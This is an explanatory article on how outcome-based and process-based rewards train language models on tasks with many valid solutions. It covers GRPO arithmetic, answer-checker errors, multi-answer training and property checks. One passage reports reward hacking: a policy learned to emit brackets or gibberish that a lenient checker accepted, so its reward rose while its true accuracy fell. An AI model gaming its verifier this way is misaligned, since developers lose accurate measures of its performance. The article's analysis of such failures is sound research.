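# Process-based and outcome-based rewards for training models on tasks with many valid solutions

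## How rewards train a model, and what it means for a task to have many solutions

Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it attempt tasks and giving each attempt a score, called a reward. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, usually use it late in training, once a model can already write fluent text and follow instructions. Human raters can supply the reward, but a program can compute it instead for much of mathematics, programming and work with software tools.

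A program can compute a reward from the result of an attempt or from the steps the model took to reach it. The choice matters most for tasks with many correct solutions. If the program accepts only one of those solutions, it will reject the other correct ones, and the model will learn to avoid them.

### The training loop

The older way to teach a language model a task is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked examples that someone has to produce. *Beyond Pipelines* (Sang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of AI agents, points out that writing out every step of a long task, such as researching and drafting a report, is very expensive and often infeasible. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because it needs only a way to score attempts. It also leaves the model free to find a method that nobody wrote down.

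The judge can be a trained model that predicts what people would prefer, or it can be a program. *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's handbook (Verma, 2026), lists the usual programs: a unit test, an exact-match check, or a score for partial overlap with the right answer.

The policy is the model being trained, viewed as a rule that assigns probabilities to what it writes or does next. Textbooks write it as π_θ(a | s), the probability of action a in situation s, where θ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task by the policy, including any tool calls and their results. A verifier is any program or model that determines whether an output earns reward. Training adjusts θ to maximize the average reward over the policy's rollouts.

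*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek used this loop to train a model to reason. Each training step used 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions, and simple rules scored all 512. For a mathematics problem, the model had to put its final answer in a fixed place, such as a box, so that a program could compare it with the known answer. For a programming problem, the verifier ran the code against prepared test cases. The rules also rewarded rollouts that kept their reasoning between designated tags, but they did not score the content of the reasoning. An optimisation algorithm then adjusted the parameters to make the better-scored rollouts more probable, and the adjusted policy generated later rollouts.

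### From rewards to advantages

A reward of 1 carries little information by itself, since on an easy task nearly every rollout earns it. Training needs a baseline for comparison. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second model, typically about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), does without the second model. It samples a group of rollouts for the same task and takes their average reward as the baseline. The advantage of rollout i is

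A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation

where r_i is the reward of that rollout, and the mean and standard deviation run over the rewards of the whole group.

A school algebra problem from Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, will serve as an example. The denominator of a fraction is 7 less than 3 times its numerator, and the fraction equals 2/5. The numerator is 14. Suppose the policy writes four rollouts and one of them is right:

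| Rollout | Final answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 2 | 35 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 3 | 7 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 4 | −14 | 0 | −0.58 |

The mean reward is 0.25. The squared deviation is 0.5625 for the correct rollout and 0.0625 for each of the other three. These average 0.1875, so the standard deviation is the square root of 0.1875, or 0.433. The correct rollout therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73, and each of the others has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58.

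The optimiser raises the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) in rollout 1 and lowers the probability of every token in the other three, in proportion to these numbers. DeepSeek's version also limits how much a single update can change these probabilities, and penalises drift from an earlier copy of the model.

If two of the four rollouts had been right, the advantages would have been +1 and −1, so a success counts for more when it is rare. When all four earn the same reward, whether all are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. *VeriGate* (2026) gives this as one reason for adding feedback on individual steps. The version of GRPO in *Future-as-Label* (2026), a method for training models on forecasts, subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, which would give advantages of +0.75 and −0.25 in the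 original example.

Applying one advantage to a whole rollout has a different weakness. Suppose the model wrote the fraction as 2k/5k in rollout 3, correctly found k = 7, and forgot to double it. Every line but the last was sound, yet training makes all of them less likely. Researchers call this the credit-assignment problem. The reward often arrives only after a long series of choices, and, as *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains, nothing directly shows the learner which choice deserves the credit or the blame. Successful rollouts have the same problem. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) notes that when agents operate graphical interfaces, useful and redundant actions within one rollout get the same signal.

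### Outcome rewards and process rewards

An outcome reward depends only on the final result of a rollout, while a process reward depends on the rollout's steps, such as lines of reasoning or tool calls.

Process-based and outcome-based rewards differ in what the verifier examines, not in when the reward arrives. *DeepSeekMath* describes a process reward that arrives at the end of each reasoning step. The algorithm normalises the step scores across the whole group, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onward. If a step has a normalised score of +0.5 and the next and final step has −1.5, the tokens in the earlier step have an advantage of −1.0. *TIER* (Kulkarni, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a system for training models to use tools, instead checks the calls in a rollout and adds the results into one number for the whole attempt. The part of that number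 that comes from the calls is still a process reward.

Outcome rewards need an answer key or a test. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) uses school math problems whose answers are all whole numbers, so a program can check them by comparing two strings of characters. Code needs test cases instead. Neither method requires anyone to look at how the model reached its result.

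Unlike outcome rewards, process rewards require a way to judge intermediate steps. One way is to have people label them. Uesato and colleagues had annotators find the first step that either stated something false or put the correct solution out of reach unless the model undid that step. They used people because they had no reliable program for judging intermediate steps. Lightman and colleagues had labellers mark steps as positive, negative or neutral, and a process reward model can then learn to predict such labels. For tool use, a developer can store a reference sequence, a list of calls that solves the task in one particular way, and compare the policy's calls with it. The developer can also execute the calls in a running environment, where a program can observe which of them fail.

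### Many paths and many results

A task can have many correct solutions in two senses, and they cause trouble for different rewards.

Some tasks, like the fraction problem, have one right answer and many ways to reach it. A solver can call the numerator x and solve x / (3x − 7) = 2/5, or can write the fraction as 2k/5k, find k = 7 from 5k = 6k − 7, and double it. Both methods give 14, just as different proofs of a known value all arrive at that value. Such cases are common in tool use. In an example from Kulkarni and colleagues, an agent looking for Japanese restaurants in San Diego with ratings above 4.2 can filter by cuisine and then by rating, or the other way round. *EnvFactory* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which builds software environments for training agents, adds that independent calls that only read data can be made in any order, and that a parameter such as a limit may differ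 between equally valid runs.

Other tasks have many acceptable results. Two programmers can fix the same bug with different patches. A chemist can often make a molecule by several synthesis routes, which are series of reactions that start from available materials. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the examples of reversing a list in Python, which many differently written programs do equally well, and drug discovery, where several molecules may share the highest score.

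Many acceptable results break answer matching. A verifier that holds one stored patch rejects every other patch that works, and under GRPO the harm goes beyond a missed reward. Suppose two of four rollouts contain a working patch and the verifier recognises only one of them. Both deserve an advantage of +1. The recognised patch gets +1.73 and the other gets −0.58, the same as the two failures, so training makes a correct solution less likely. (Answer checkers can also go wrong where there is only one right answer, for example over formatting.)

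When a task has one correct answer but many valid paths to it, answer matching still works because every valid path ends in the stored answer. Comparing the model's steps with a reference sequence fails because it penalises the model for taking a sound path that differs from the reference. This comparison also tends to fail when a task has many acceptable results, since different results usually require different steps. A verifier that judges each step on its merits, without a stored path, could in principle accept every valid path.

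Which description fits a task depends partly on what the verifier compares. Two database queries with different wording may return the same rows, so the task has many acceptable results if the verifier compares the text of the queries, but many paths to one answer if it runs them and compares the rows. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes different correct programs for a programming exercise as different approaches to a single well-specified task. It contrasts them with medical diagnosis, where several conditions may be right answers for the same symptoms. Synthesis routes are harder to classify, because every proposed route ends in the same molecule on paper and the open question is whether the reactions would work.

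If a task has only a few acceptable results, a developer can store them all. Puri and colleagues replace the single reference answer with a set of valid answers and reward any member of it. Nobody can list every working bug fix, so the verifier for that task has to be a property check, which tests whether a result meets the task's requirements without comparing it with a stored answer. Puri and colleagues also want the model to produce several different answers to one question. That aim is more demanding than accepting any correct answer, which a reward can do without encouraging variety.

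### An example with tool calls

A tool call is a request that the model writes for another program to execute, such as a query to a booking system. Kulkarni and colleagues illustrate chained tool calls with the question "What is the weather at the destination of my next flight?" The model has to find the flight, then its destination, then the weather. Each tool has a schema, a formal description of its name, its parameters and their types. Kulkarni and colleagues use `API_RESPONSE_0` to stand for the result of call 0, so the model can write a later call before it knows that result.

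Suppose that the user's next flight goes from Oslo to Lisbon, that it is raining in Oslo, and that the sun is out in Lisbon. With a small set of imaginary tools, the agent could write any of these sequences:

```
Sequence A: valid, returns "sunny"
0: get_next_flight()
1: get_destination(flight = API_RESPONSE_0)
2: get_weather(city = API_RESPONSE_1)

Sequence B: valid, returns "sunny"
0: list_upcoming_flights()
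1: pick_earliest(flights = API_RESPONSE_0)
2: get_destination(flight = API_RESPONSE_1)
3: get_weather(city = API_RESPONSE_2)

Sequence C: runs without error, returns "rain"
0: get_next_flight()
1: get_origin(flight = API_RESPONSE_0)
2: get_weather(city = API_RESPONSE_1)
```

Sequences A and B reach the same answer in different ways. Sequence C looks up the weather in the wrong city, but it still fits every schema because `get_origin` takes a flight and returns a city, and `get_weather` accepts any city. C also resembles A more closely than B does, since C differs from A in one tool name, while B replaces A's first call with two others.

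An outcome reward with "sunny" as its reference answer gives credit to A and B but not to C. It would also give credit to C on a day when both cities had the same weather. The reference answer stays correct only as long as the weather data do not change, so training on such questions requires tools with repeatable outputs. Kulkarni and colleagues' tools return the same result every time.

A fourth rollout, D, calls `get_weather` without naming a city and stops with an error. The outcome rewards for A, B, C and D are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. C needed only one different tool name to be correct, while D had made little progress, but training discourages both equally. A reward for calls that run would score C above D, but it would also score C as high as A. A reward for similarity to A could well rank C above B.

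## Comparing the final answer with a reference

An answer matcher is the simplest verifier for an outcome reward. It finds the final answer in the policy's text, rewrites it in a standard form and compares it with the reference answer. Some matchers only compare characters. Others use algebra software to test whether two expressions are equal, or accept numbers that differ by less than a fixed tolerance. The reward is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

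Comparing the final answer with a reference works well as long as every correct solution ends in an answer that the matcher recognises. When some don't, more groups of rollouts contain only zero scores, so the policy learns nothing from them, and the remaining groups can push the policy away from correct solutions.

### Groups that teach nothing

GRPO learns nothing from a group whose rollouts all earn the same reward. Suppose each rollout succeeds independently with probability p. All G rollouts in a group fail with probability (1 − p)^G, and all succeed with probability p^G, so the share of empty groups is

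(1 − p)^G + p^G

If the policy solves a task 20% of the time, about 17% of groups of eight are empty, meaning that all eight attempts get the same reward (0.8^8 is 0.168, and 0.2^8 is close to zero). If the matcher accepts only a quarter of the correct solutions because the rest differ from the reference, the measured success rate falls to 5% and about 66% of groups are empty (0.95^8 is 0.663). The share of groups that provide a training signal drops from 83% to 34%, even though the policy is as good as before.

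Larger groups help, at a price:

| Rollouts per group | Empty groups if the matcher accepts every correct solution | Empty groups if it accepts a quarter of them |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 41% | 81% |
| 8 | 17% | 66% |
| 16 | 3% | 44% |
| 32 | 0.1% | 19% |

To get back to 17% with the faulty matcher, a developer would need about 35 rollouts per group instead of eight.

Real training produces more empty groups than the formula predicts, because tasks differ in difficulty. If the policy never solves half of the tasks and solves the other half 40% of the time, its average success rate is still 20%, but 51% of groups of eight are empty. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, prove that applying the formula to the average success rate never overstates the share of empty groups. They trained a nine-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's open Qwen family on GSM8K,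 a dataset of school word problems. Of the 800 groups of four rollouts they logged in one run, 55% had only wrong answers and 14% had only right answers, so 69% were empty. At the model's average success rate of about 25%, the formula predicts 32%. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports that 85% of groups were empty at the worst point of training.

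The waste had a large effect on what the model learned. With groups of four, GRPO raised accuracy from 25.5% to only 28.4% in 200 steps, whereas it reached 81.7% with groups of eight. Nie and colleagues also tried a fixed baseline, which gives every correct rollout an advantage of +1 and every incorrect one −1, regardless of the rest of the group. Accuracy then reached 73.8% even with groups of four. However, the fixed baseline depends on a reliable checker. If a matcher rejects all eight rollouts in a group and three of them are correct, the fixed baseline would penalise those three, while GRPO would not.

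On easy tasks, by contrast, a faulty matcher reduces the number of empty groups. A policy that succeeds 90% of the time gets all eight rollouts right in 43% of groups, and these groups are empty if the matcher accepts every correct solution. If the matcher accepts only a quarter of correct solutions, at random, 13% of groups are empty. But when all eight rollouts are right, the policy can learn only from the difference between correct solutions that match the reference and correct solutions that don't.

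### Correct solutions that training suppresses

A small example shows what the policy learns from such differences. Suppose the policy chooses among a few options, and picks option i with probability

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

where z_i is a score that training can raise or lower. The expected reward is V = Σ_j p_j r_j. Raising z_i makes option i more likely and every other option less likely. The derivative of p_i with respect to z_i is p_i(1 − p_i), and the derivative of any other p_j is −p_i p_j. Adding up the effects on V gives the expected gradient on option i:

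p_i (r_i − V)

An option gains if its reward is above the policy's current average and loses if it is below.

Let A and B be two correct solutions to the same task, each with probability 0.3, and let errors make up the other 0.4. If the matcher rewards only A, the expected reward V is 0.3. The gradient is 0.3 × 0.7 = +0.21 on A, 0.3 × (−0.3) = −0.09 on B, and 0.4 × (−0.3) = −0.12 on the errors. Training suppresses B although it is correct. B and the errors earn the same reward, so their gradients differ only because the policy picks them at different rates. If the verifier rewards both solutions, V is 0.6 and the gradient is +0.12 on each solution and −0.24 on the errors, twice as large as before.

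The problem is worse when the policy favors the correct solution that the matcher doesn't recognize. Suppose A has a probability of 0.05, B 0.55 and the errors 0.4, and again only A is rewarded. The gradients are +0.0475, −0.0275 and −0.02, so training pushes harder against B than against the errors. After a small step, A gains slightly less probability than B loses and the errors gain the difference, so for a while the policy becomes less likely to give a correct answer.

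On a single task, the policy will eventually settle on A, which is correct. But a training set holds thousands of tasks, and what the policy learns on one carries over to others. If all the references follow one convention, such as writing fractions in lowest terms, the policy can learn it easily. If each reference is just whichever solution the dataset's author wrote down, there is no convention to learn, and training discourages sound methods on one task that the policy may need on the next.

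### Random and systematic errors

How much harm a matcher does depends on which correct rollouts it rejects, and not only on how many. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, start from a simple model in which errors are random. A correct rollout earns an average reward of 1 minus the false negative rate, which is the share of correct outputs that the verifier rejects. An incorrect rollout earns an average reward equal to the false positive rate, the share of incorrect outputs that the verifier accepts. The difference between the two averages is

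J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so the learning signal depends on J, the difference between the average rewards for correct and incorrect work. The signal is multiplied by J, and dividing by the standard deviation adds a further factor. A perfect verifier has a J of 1. When J is zero, correct and incorrect work receive the same reward on average and the policy learns nothing. When J is negative, training favours errors.

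In the first example above, rewarding only A rejects half of all correct rollouts. A verifier that tossed a coin over every correct rollout would reject half of them too, so J is 0.5 in both cases, but the gradients differ:

| Verifier | A | B | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts A and B | +0.12 | +0.12 | −0.24 |
| Accepts each correct rollout half of the time, at random | +0.06 | +0.06 | −0.12 |
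| Accepts only A | +0.21 | −0.09 | −0.12 |

Random rejection halves the ideal gradients, so the policy learns the right thing more slowly. Rejecting B every time changes what the policy learns.

Experiments with random errors mostly agree with the theory. Gupta and Joshi describe one in which researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, which makes J equal to 0.2. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. But a Llama model of similar size collapsed when researchers flipped 30%, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. False positives also seem to do more harm than false negatives at the same J. In a code-generation study with a J of 0.3, the score was 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 for clean rewards.

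The matcher errors that matter for tasks with many valid solutions are systematic. A matcher that rejects a particular correct solution will reject it every time, so sampling more rollouts doesn't average the error away. The policy can learn to avoid the rejected forms, as it did in a controlled experiment where the checker rejected English answers and the policy learned to answer in Chinese. When false negatives covered a whole domain, the policy couldn't avoid them by changing the form of its answers, and accuracy stopped improving. Rejections also cluster by task. One study in the survey found a correlation of 0.53 between checker failures across eight rollouts of the same question, although the question's difficulty may explain part of it. Clustering makes the matcher more likely to reject every correct rollout in a group.

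### How often answer checkers are wrong

A checker's precision is the share of the answers it accepts that are correct, and its recall is the share of correct answers that it accepts. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured both for three widely used rule-based checkers in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. They used a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model's answers to questions from four mathematics datasets and one general science dataset, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o judge which answers were correct. Human annotators agreed closely with GPT-4o on a sample of 1,000.

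Precision was 0.98 or higher throughout. Recall was lower:

| Checker | Standard competition problems | Hardest mathematics dataset | Average of four mathematics datasets | General science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Hugging Face | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.47 |

The VERL checker mostly compares strings, while the other two can interpret LaTeX, the notation in which models usually write formulas. Even so, those two reject some correct answers. In one example, the reference is π/4 and the model's answer is 45°. In another, the reference is the symbol for "n choose 4" and the model wrote out n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24. Huang and colleagues also found that recall was lower for stronger models, because they solve harder questions whose answers take more complicated forms. Developers therefore can't expect the problem to fade as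 the policy improves.

Because the checkers produce almost no false positives, J is roughly equal to recall. By that measure, they preserve about nine tenths of the signal in mathematics but only between a third and three fifths in general science.

*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) collected 226,000 mathematics answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. It counted a rejection as mistaken only if two separate language models both judged the answer correct, which they did for 87,000 answers, or 38.5%. A manual check of 200 of those 87,000 found one error. The 38.5% is a share of rejections, not of correct answers, so it is compatible with high recall. Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers and 800 are correct. A checker with a recall of 0.86 and no false positives rejects 112 correct answers along with the 200 wrong ones, so 36% of its rejections are mistakes.

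Most of the mistakes that Xu and colleagues classified came from answers containing ordinary language, and then from formatting and notation, such as an interval in place of an inequality. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) isolated the effect of form by rewriting reference answers without changing their meaning, so any rejection was an error. Four checker configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. For one of them, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures within the range of answers it is meant to handle, and a full stop at the end could be enough to cause a rejection. The percentages are not estimates of errors in training, because models don't produce these rewrites at the same rates in practice, but they do show that the errors follow fixed rules. Checkers can also accept wrong answers according to a fixed rule. One checker, whose tolerance is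 a ten-thousandth of the reference, rejected every answer that was off by one when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted every such answer from 10,000 upwards.

All of these measurements use questions that mostly have one right answer, which can be written in several forms. Tasks with several different correct results are harder to grade this way, because a better parser can't match results that aren't equivalent. On such tasks, the matcher's recall is the share of correct rollouts that reach the stored result.

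### What repairing the checker gains

Xu and colleagues also measured false negatives while training two seven-billion-parameter Qwen models with GRPO, using eight rollouts for each of 5,000 difficult questions. Early in training, the checker found no correct rollout for 50% of the questions, but the true figure was 35%. Without the checker's mistakes, the model could have learned from a good part of the questions it seemed to have failed on every rollout.

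To fix this, they trained TinyV, a small language model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 159,000 examples, each with an answer, its reference and a verdict on whether the two are equivalent. When used to train another model, TinyV checks only the answers that the rule-based checker has rejected, which keeps the overhead to about 6%.

| Model and benchmark | Rule-based checker | With TinyV |
|---|---|---|
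| Qwen2.5-7B, average of four benchmarks | 51.8% | 54.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HardVerify-Math only | 58.6% | 68.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average of four benchmarks | 57.2% | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HardVerify-Math only | 62.7% | 69.1% |

Most of the improvement is on HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 questions that Xu and colleagues picked because their answers are hard for rules to check. On the other three benchmarks, the average gain is 0.2 points for the first model and 1.6 for the second. These figures may understate the benefit, because a rule-based checker graded those benchmarks and could have rejected correct answers there too. But the training questions were ones on which the checker was known to fail, so training on a typical dataset would probably produce smaller gains.

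Huang and colleagues got a similar result with an ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model as the second opinion. Average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks rose from 55.0% to 57.3%, and training took 25.7% longer. In general science, where rules miss more, a model that other researchers had trained to check answers raised accuracy from 41.4% to 45.0% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions.

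But a more flexible checker is easier to fool. Huang and colleagues trained their own second-opinion model to be more accurate, but after about 450 steps the policy began to produce single brackets or long runs of gibberish, which the checker accepted. The training reward rose sharply while the true success rate fell. In general science, the resulting policy scored 35.9%, slightly below the model before any training. A checker that gives its verdict without first writing out any reasoning did not have this problem in their mathematics runs. Gupta and Joshi point out that TinyV's false positive rate during training is unknown.

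The evidence also comes from a narrow set of models. Of the 46 studies in the survey that train a policy, 44 use Qwen. In one of them, random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. This makes small differences between checkers hard to interpret on such a model.

### Training a model to give several answers

A second opinion on equivalence can't help when the policy's answer is correct and really is different from the reference. As the previous section explained, Puri and colleagues store a set of valid answers instead. They also change what the policy has to produce. After one stretch of reasoning, it writes K different answers, and the reward is the number of them that belong to the stored set:

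R = Σ_i 1[a_i is in the set of valid answers]

where the bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose a patient has a fever and pain in the lower right abdomen, and the stored set contains appendicitis and kidney stone. A list of appendicitis, kidney stone and gastritis earns 2. Writing appendicitis three times would exploit the sum, so a separate rule requires the answers to differ.

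In another version, the model attaches a confidence q_i to each answer, and the reward subtracts the average of (q_i − correct_i)², where correct_i is 1 if the answer is valid and 0 otherwise. With confidences of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 in the example, the penalty is (0.04 + 0.25 + 0.04) / 3 = 0.11 and the reward is 1.89. The expected penalty is smallest when each confidence equals the chance that the answer is valid.

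Puri and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model to give three answers, and compared it with another that they trained to give one answer and sampled three times. They used medical cases with several acceptable diagnoses, trivia questions from which they had removed some necessary information, and short programming exercises.

| Task | Training | Correct answers per set of three | Accuracy of one answer | Tokens per set |
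|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Single answer | 0.62 | 50% | 1,191 |
| Diagnosis | Several answers | 0.79 | 42% | 677 |
| Trivia | Single answer | 0.17 | 19% | 1,466 |
| Trivia | Several answers | 0.27 | 19% | 544 |
| Programming | Single answer | 0.98 | 29% | 512 |
| Programming | Several answers | 1.35 | 49% | 235 |

(For the model that gives several answers, the accuracy column refers to the first answer in its list.)

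The model with the new training found more correct answers on every task. It also used fewer tokens, since it doesn't have to repeat its reasoning for each answer. Its answers were more varied too. In 30 diagnoses per case, it named about eight different conditions, while the single-answer model named about four. When asked for a list of three, the single-answer model averaged 0.67 correct diagnoses, so most of the gain on that task came from the training rather than the prompt.

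In the diagnosis rows, the first answer is right less often after the newer training, so a user who wants only one diagnosis is better off with the older training. The large gain in programming needs some caution because the baseline is weak. The single-answer model scored 29%, below the 34% that the model reached before training when asked for three programs. The programming task also used unit tests instead of a stored set of answers, so it provides little evidence about matching answers to a reference.

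Storing a set doesn't solve the original problem for valid answers missing from it, and diagnoses are still compared by exact string match. Rewarding the number of correct answers also gives the policy little incentive to make them differ in substance. *Vector Policy Optimization* (Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues, 2026) found that when a model was trained with a single fixed score, its answer sets stopped becoming more varied early in training. The paper's method splits the score into components, draws random weights for them, and rewards the set for its best answer under each draw. Suppose one answer meets only the first of two requirements and another meets only the second. With random weights that add up to 1, a set containing both earns 0.75 on average, while two copies of either answer earn 0.5. The method matched or beat the strongest single-score methods on four tasks when a search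 procedure could choose among many candidates.

### Rewarding answers near the reference

For open questions, it is often impossible to collect a complete set of answers. *DARL* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) keeps the single reference but ties the policy to it less closely. It builds on an earlier method, RLPR, in which the policy writes its reasoning and the reward, r_ref, is the average probability it then gives to the tokens of the reference answer, rather than the result of comparing answers. Reasoning that makes the reference more likely gets a higher reward, but the policy also learns to favour the reference's exact wording.

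DARL computes the same average for the answer that the policy actually wrote, r_own, and adds a small bonus:

reward = α · r_ref + β · d, where d = max(r_ref − r_own, 0)

The bonus applies only if d is at most r_ref / γ. By default, α is 0.99, β is 0.01 and γ is 10. Suppose r_ref is 0.80, so the limit is 0.08. If r_own is 0.75, then d is 0.05 and the reward is 0.792 + 0.0005 = 0.7925. If r_own is 0.60, then d is 0.20, which is over the limit, so there is no bonus and the reward is 0.792. The policy gets a slightly higher reward for an answer somewhat less probable than the reference, on the assumption that a small gap means the two answers agree.

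A seven-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 46.5 on seven benchmarks of logic, programming and writing when trained with DARL, and 37.0 when trained with RLPR. On six reasoning benchmarks, the averages were 51.3 and 50.0. After training with DARL, the model also gave higher probability to reworded versions of the reference answers, as intended.

The size of the improvement is surprising, because the bonus cannot exceed a thousandth of r_ref. It can affect GRPO's ranking only when the rollouts in a group have almost the same r_ref. Performance also did not rise steadily with the weight of the bonus. The average on three benchmarks was 59.2 without the bonus, 62.6 at the default weight, 60.2 at five times the default and 61.3 at ten times. Both methods started from the base version of the Qwen model, which scored 18.1 on the seven general benchmarks. The standard instruction-following version,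 trained with neither method, scored 47.4, slightly more than DARL.

DARL is best suited to questions with one answer that can be worded in many ways. Its bonus depends on an answer's probability, not its meaning. A wrong answer can therefore earn the bonus if the policy assigns it nearly the same probability as the reference, while a correct answer that is very different from the reference may fall outside the limit. For tasks such as fixing bugs or planning synthesis routes, a developer can instead test whether the result meets the task's requirements.

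### Right answers from invalid reasoning

Besides rejecting some correct work, comparing answers with a reference accepts some rollouts that reach the right answer by wrong reasoning. In the fraction problem from the previous section, the denominator is 7 less than 3 times the numerator, and the fraction equals 2/5. A rollout could multiply 7 by 2 and answer 14, which is correct, but only because 3 × 2 − 5 equals 1. The same shortcut would give a wrong answer if the denominator were 7 less than 4 times the numerator.

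Multiple-choice questions make such luck more likely. *ContextRL* (2026) gives an example in which a model chose the correct option in a question about two pairs of magnets, but misdescribed the first pair. It said that a north pole faced a south pole and the magnets attracted each other, when the picture showed two south poles facing each other. An answer matcher gives this rollout full reward. If it is the only success in a group of eight, its advantage is +2.65, and GRPO reinforces the whole rollout, including the mistaken description.

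Gupta and Joshi note that whether a correct answer reached through flawed reasoning counts as a false positive depends on what the developer wants to reward. If only the final answer matters, the matcher made no mistake. The near-perfect precision of rule-based checkers is also judged by final answers alone, so it doesn't show whether the reasoning is sound.

The problem is common. *FAPO* (2025) found that, before reinforcement learning, 20% to 40% of several models' correct rollouts contained flawed reasoning. That share fell during training but never reached zero. The flawed rollouts helped at first, because they gave a weak model some successes to build on, but later held the model back, because they earned the same reward as sound solutions. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) identified six recurring types of flawed reasoning behind the correct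 answers of a four-billion-parameter model trained on outcome rewards. In one type, miracle steps, the model reaches a crucial step or the final answer with no intelligible connection to what came before.

When a sound rollout and a flawed one end in the same answer, even a better comparison of answers can't distinguish them, so the developer has to score the steps.

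## Testing whether a result meets the requirements

An outcome reward can test whether a result meets the requirements instead of comparing it with a reference answer. For example, a bug fix earns reward if the repaired program works, whether or not it resembles the fix the project's developers wrote.

Property checks avoid the main problem with answer matching, but they produce false negatives and false positives of their own.

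### What the main checks establish

| Check | What it takes in | What a pass establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | A program, and test inputs with the expected behaviour | The program behaves as expected on those inputs |
| Comparison of query results | A database query, and the rows it should return from a test database | The query returns the right rows from that database |
| Comparison of end states | The contents of a database after a rollout, and the contents it should have | The rollout left the right records behind |
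| Proof checker | A formal statement and a proof | The proof establishes that statement |
| Forward reaction model | Proposed reactants and a target molecule | The model predicts that the reactants will produce the target |

All five ask more of a result than that it runs without error.

Comparing rows or end states still requires stored data, but the data describe the effect the task calls for, so any query or series of calls with that effect can pass. An incorrect one can also pass if the test database lacks the data needed to reveal the error. Suppose a question asks for all customers in Norway, and every Norwegian customer in the test database lives in Oslo. A query for customers in Oslo returns the right rows and passes. Adding a customer in Bergen to the database would make this query fail.

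A stored end state can also be too specific. If a user asks an agent to book any morning flight, a comparison with one stored booking rejects every other morning flight. A better test would check that the database contains exactly one new booking and that the flight leaves before noon.

### Running a proposed reaction forwards

Retrosynthesis is the task of finding reactants from which a chemist can make a target molecule. Often, several sets of reactants would work, but patent datasets usually record only one or a few of them. A model trained on these records gets no credit for a workable set that nobody recorded.

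*Single-step Retrosynthesis via Reinforcement Learning from Forward Feedback* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a system called RetroRLFF. The policy proposes a complete set of reactants. A second model with fixed parameters predicts what those reactants would produce, and a program compares the prediction with the target. Predicting the product is easier than predicting the reactants because a given set of reactants usually has one main product.

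The reward for a valid proposal is

R = 1.8c + 1.2f − cf − 1

where c is 1 if the reactants match the recorded set, f is 1 if the predicted product matches the target, and both are 0 otherwise. A proposal that the program can't read as a set of molecules earns −1, as does one for which the forward model returns an invalid product.

| Matches the record | Forward model predicts the target | Reward |
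|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Yes | No | 0.8 |
| No | Yes | 0.2 |
| No | No | −1 |

RetroRLFF therefore combines a property check with answer matching, which Lan and colleagues kept so that the model would still recover recorded reactions. Suppose the policy proposes the recorded set, an unrecorded set that passes the forward check, and two sets that fail both. The rewards are 1, 0.2, −1 and −1, with an average of −0.2. The unrecorded set is 0.4 above the average, so a method that compares rewards within a group would reinforce it. With answer matching alone, it would score the same as the failures. But if the policy proposes the recorded set three times and the unrecorded one once, the average is 0.8 and the unrecorded set falls 0.6 below it. (Lan and colleagues compare possible next tokens with the help of a trained critic, not whole proposals within a group, but the order of the four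 rewards is the same.)

Lan and colleagues started from a small model of about 50 million parameters, trained to reproduce recorded reactions. They tested it on 5,007 reactions from USPTO-50K, a standard collection drawn from United States patents. Exact-match accuracy is the share of targets for which the model's first choice matches the record. Round-trip accuracy is the share for which the forward model predicts the target from that first choice.

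| Training | Reward if only the forward check passes | Exact match | Round trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | – | 57.5% | 83.1% |
| With reinforcement learning, main setting | 0.2 | 57.9% | 90.1% |
| Alternative setting | 0 | 48.7% | 93.8% |
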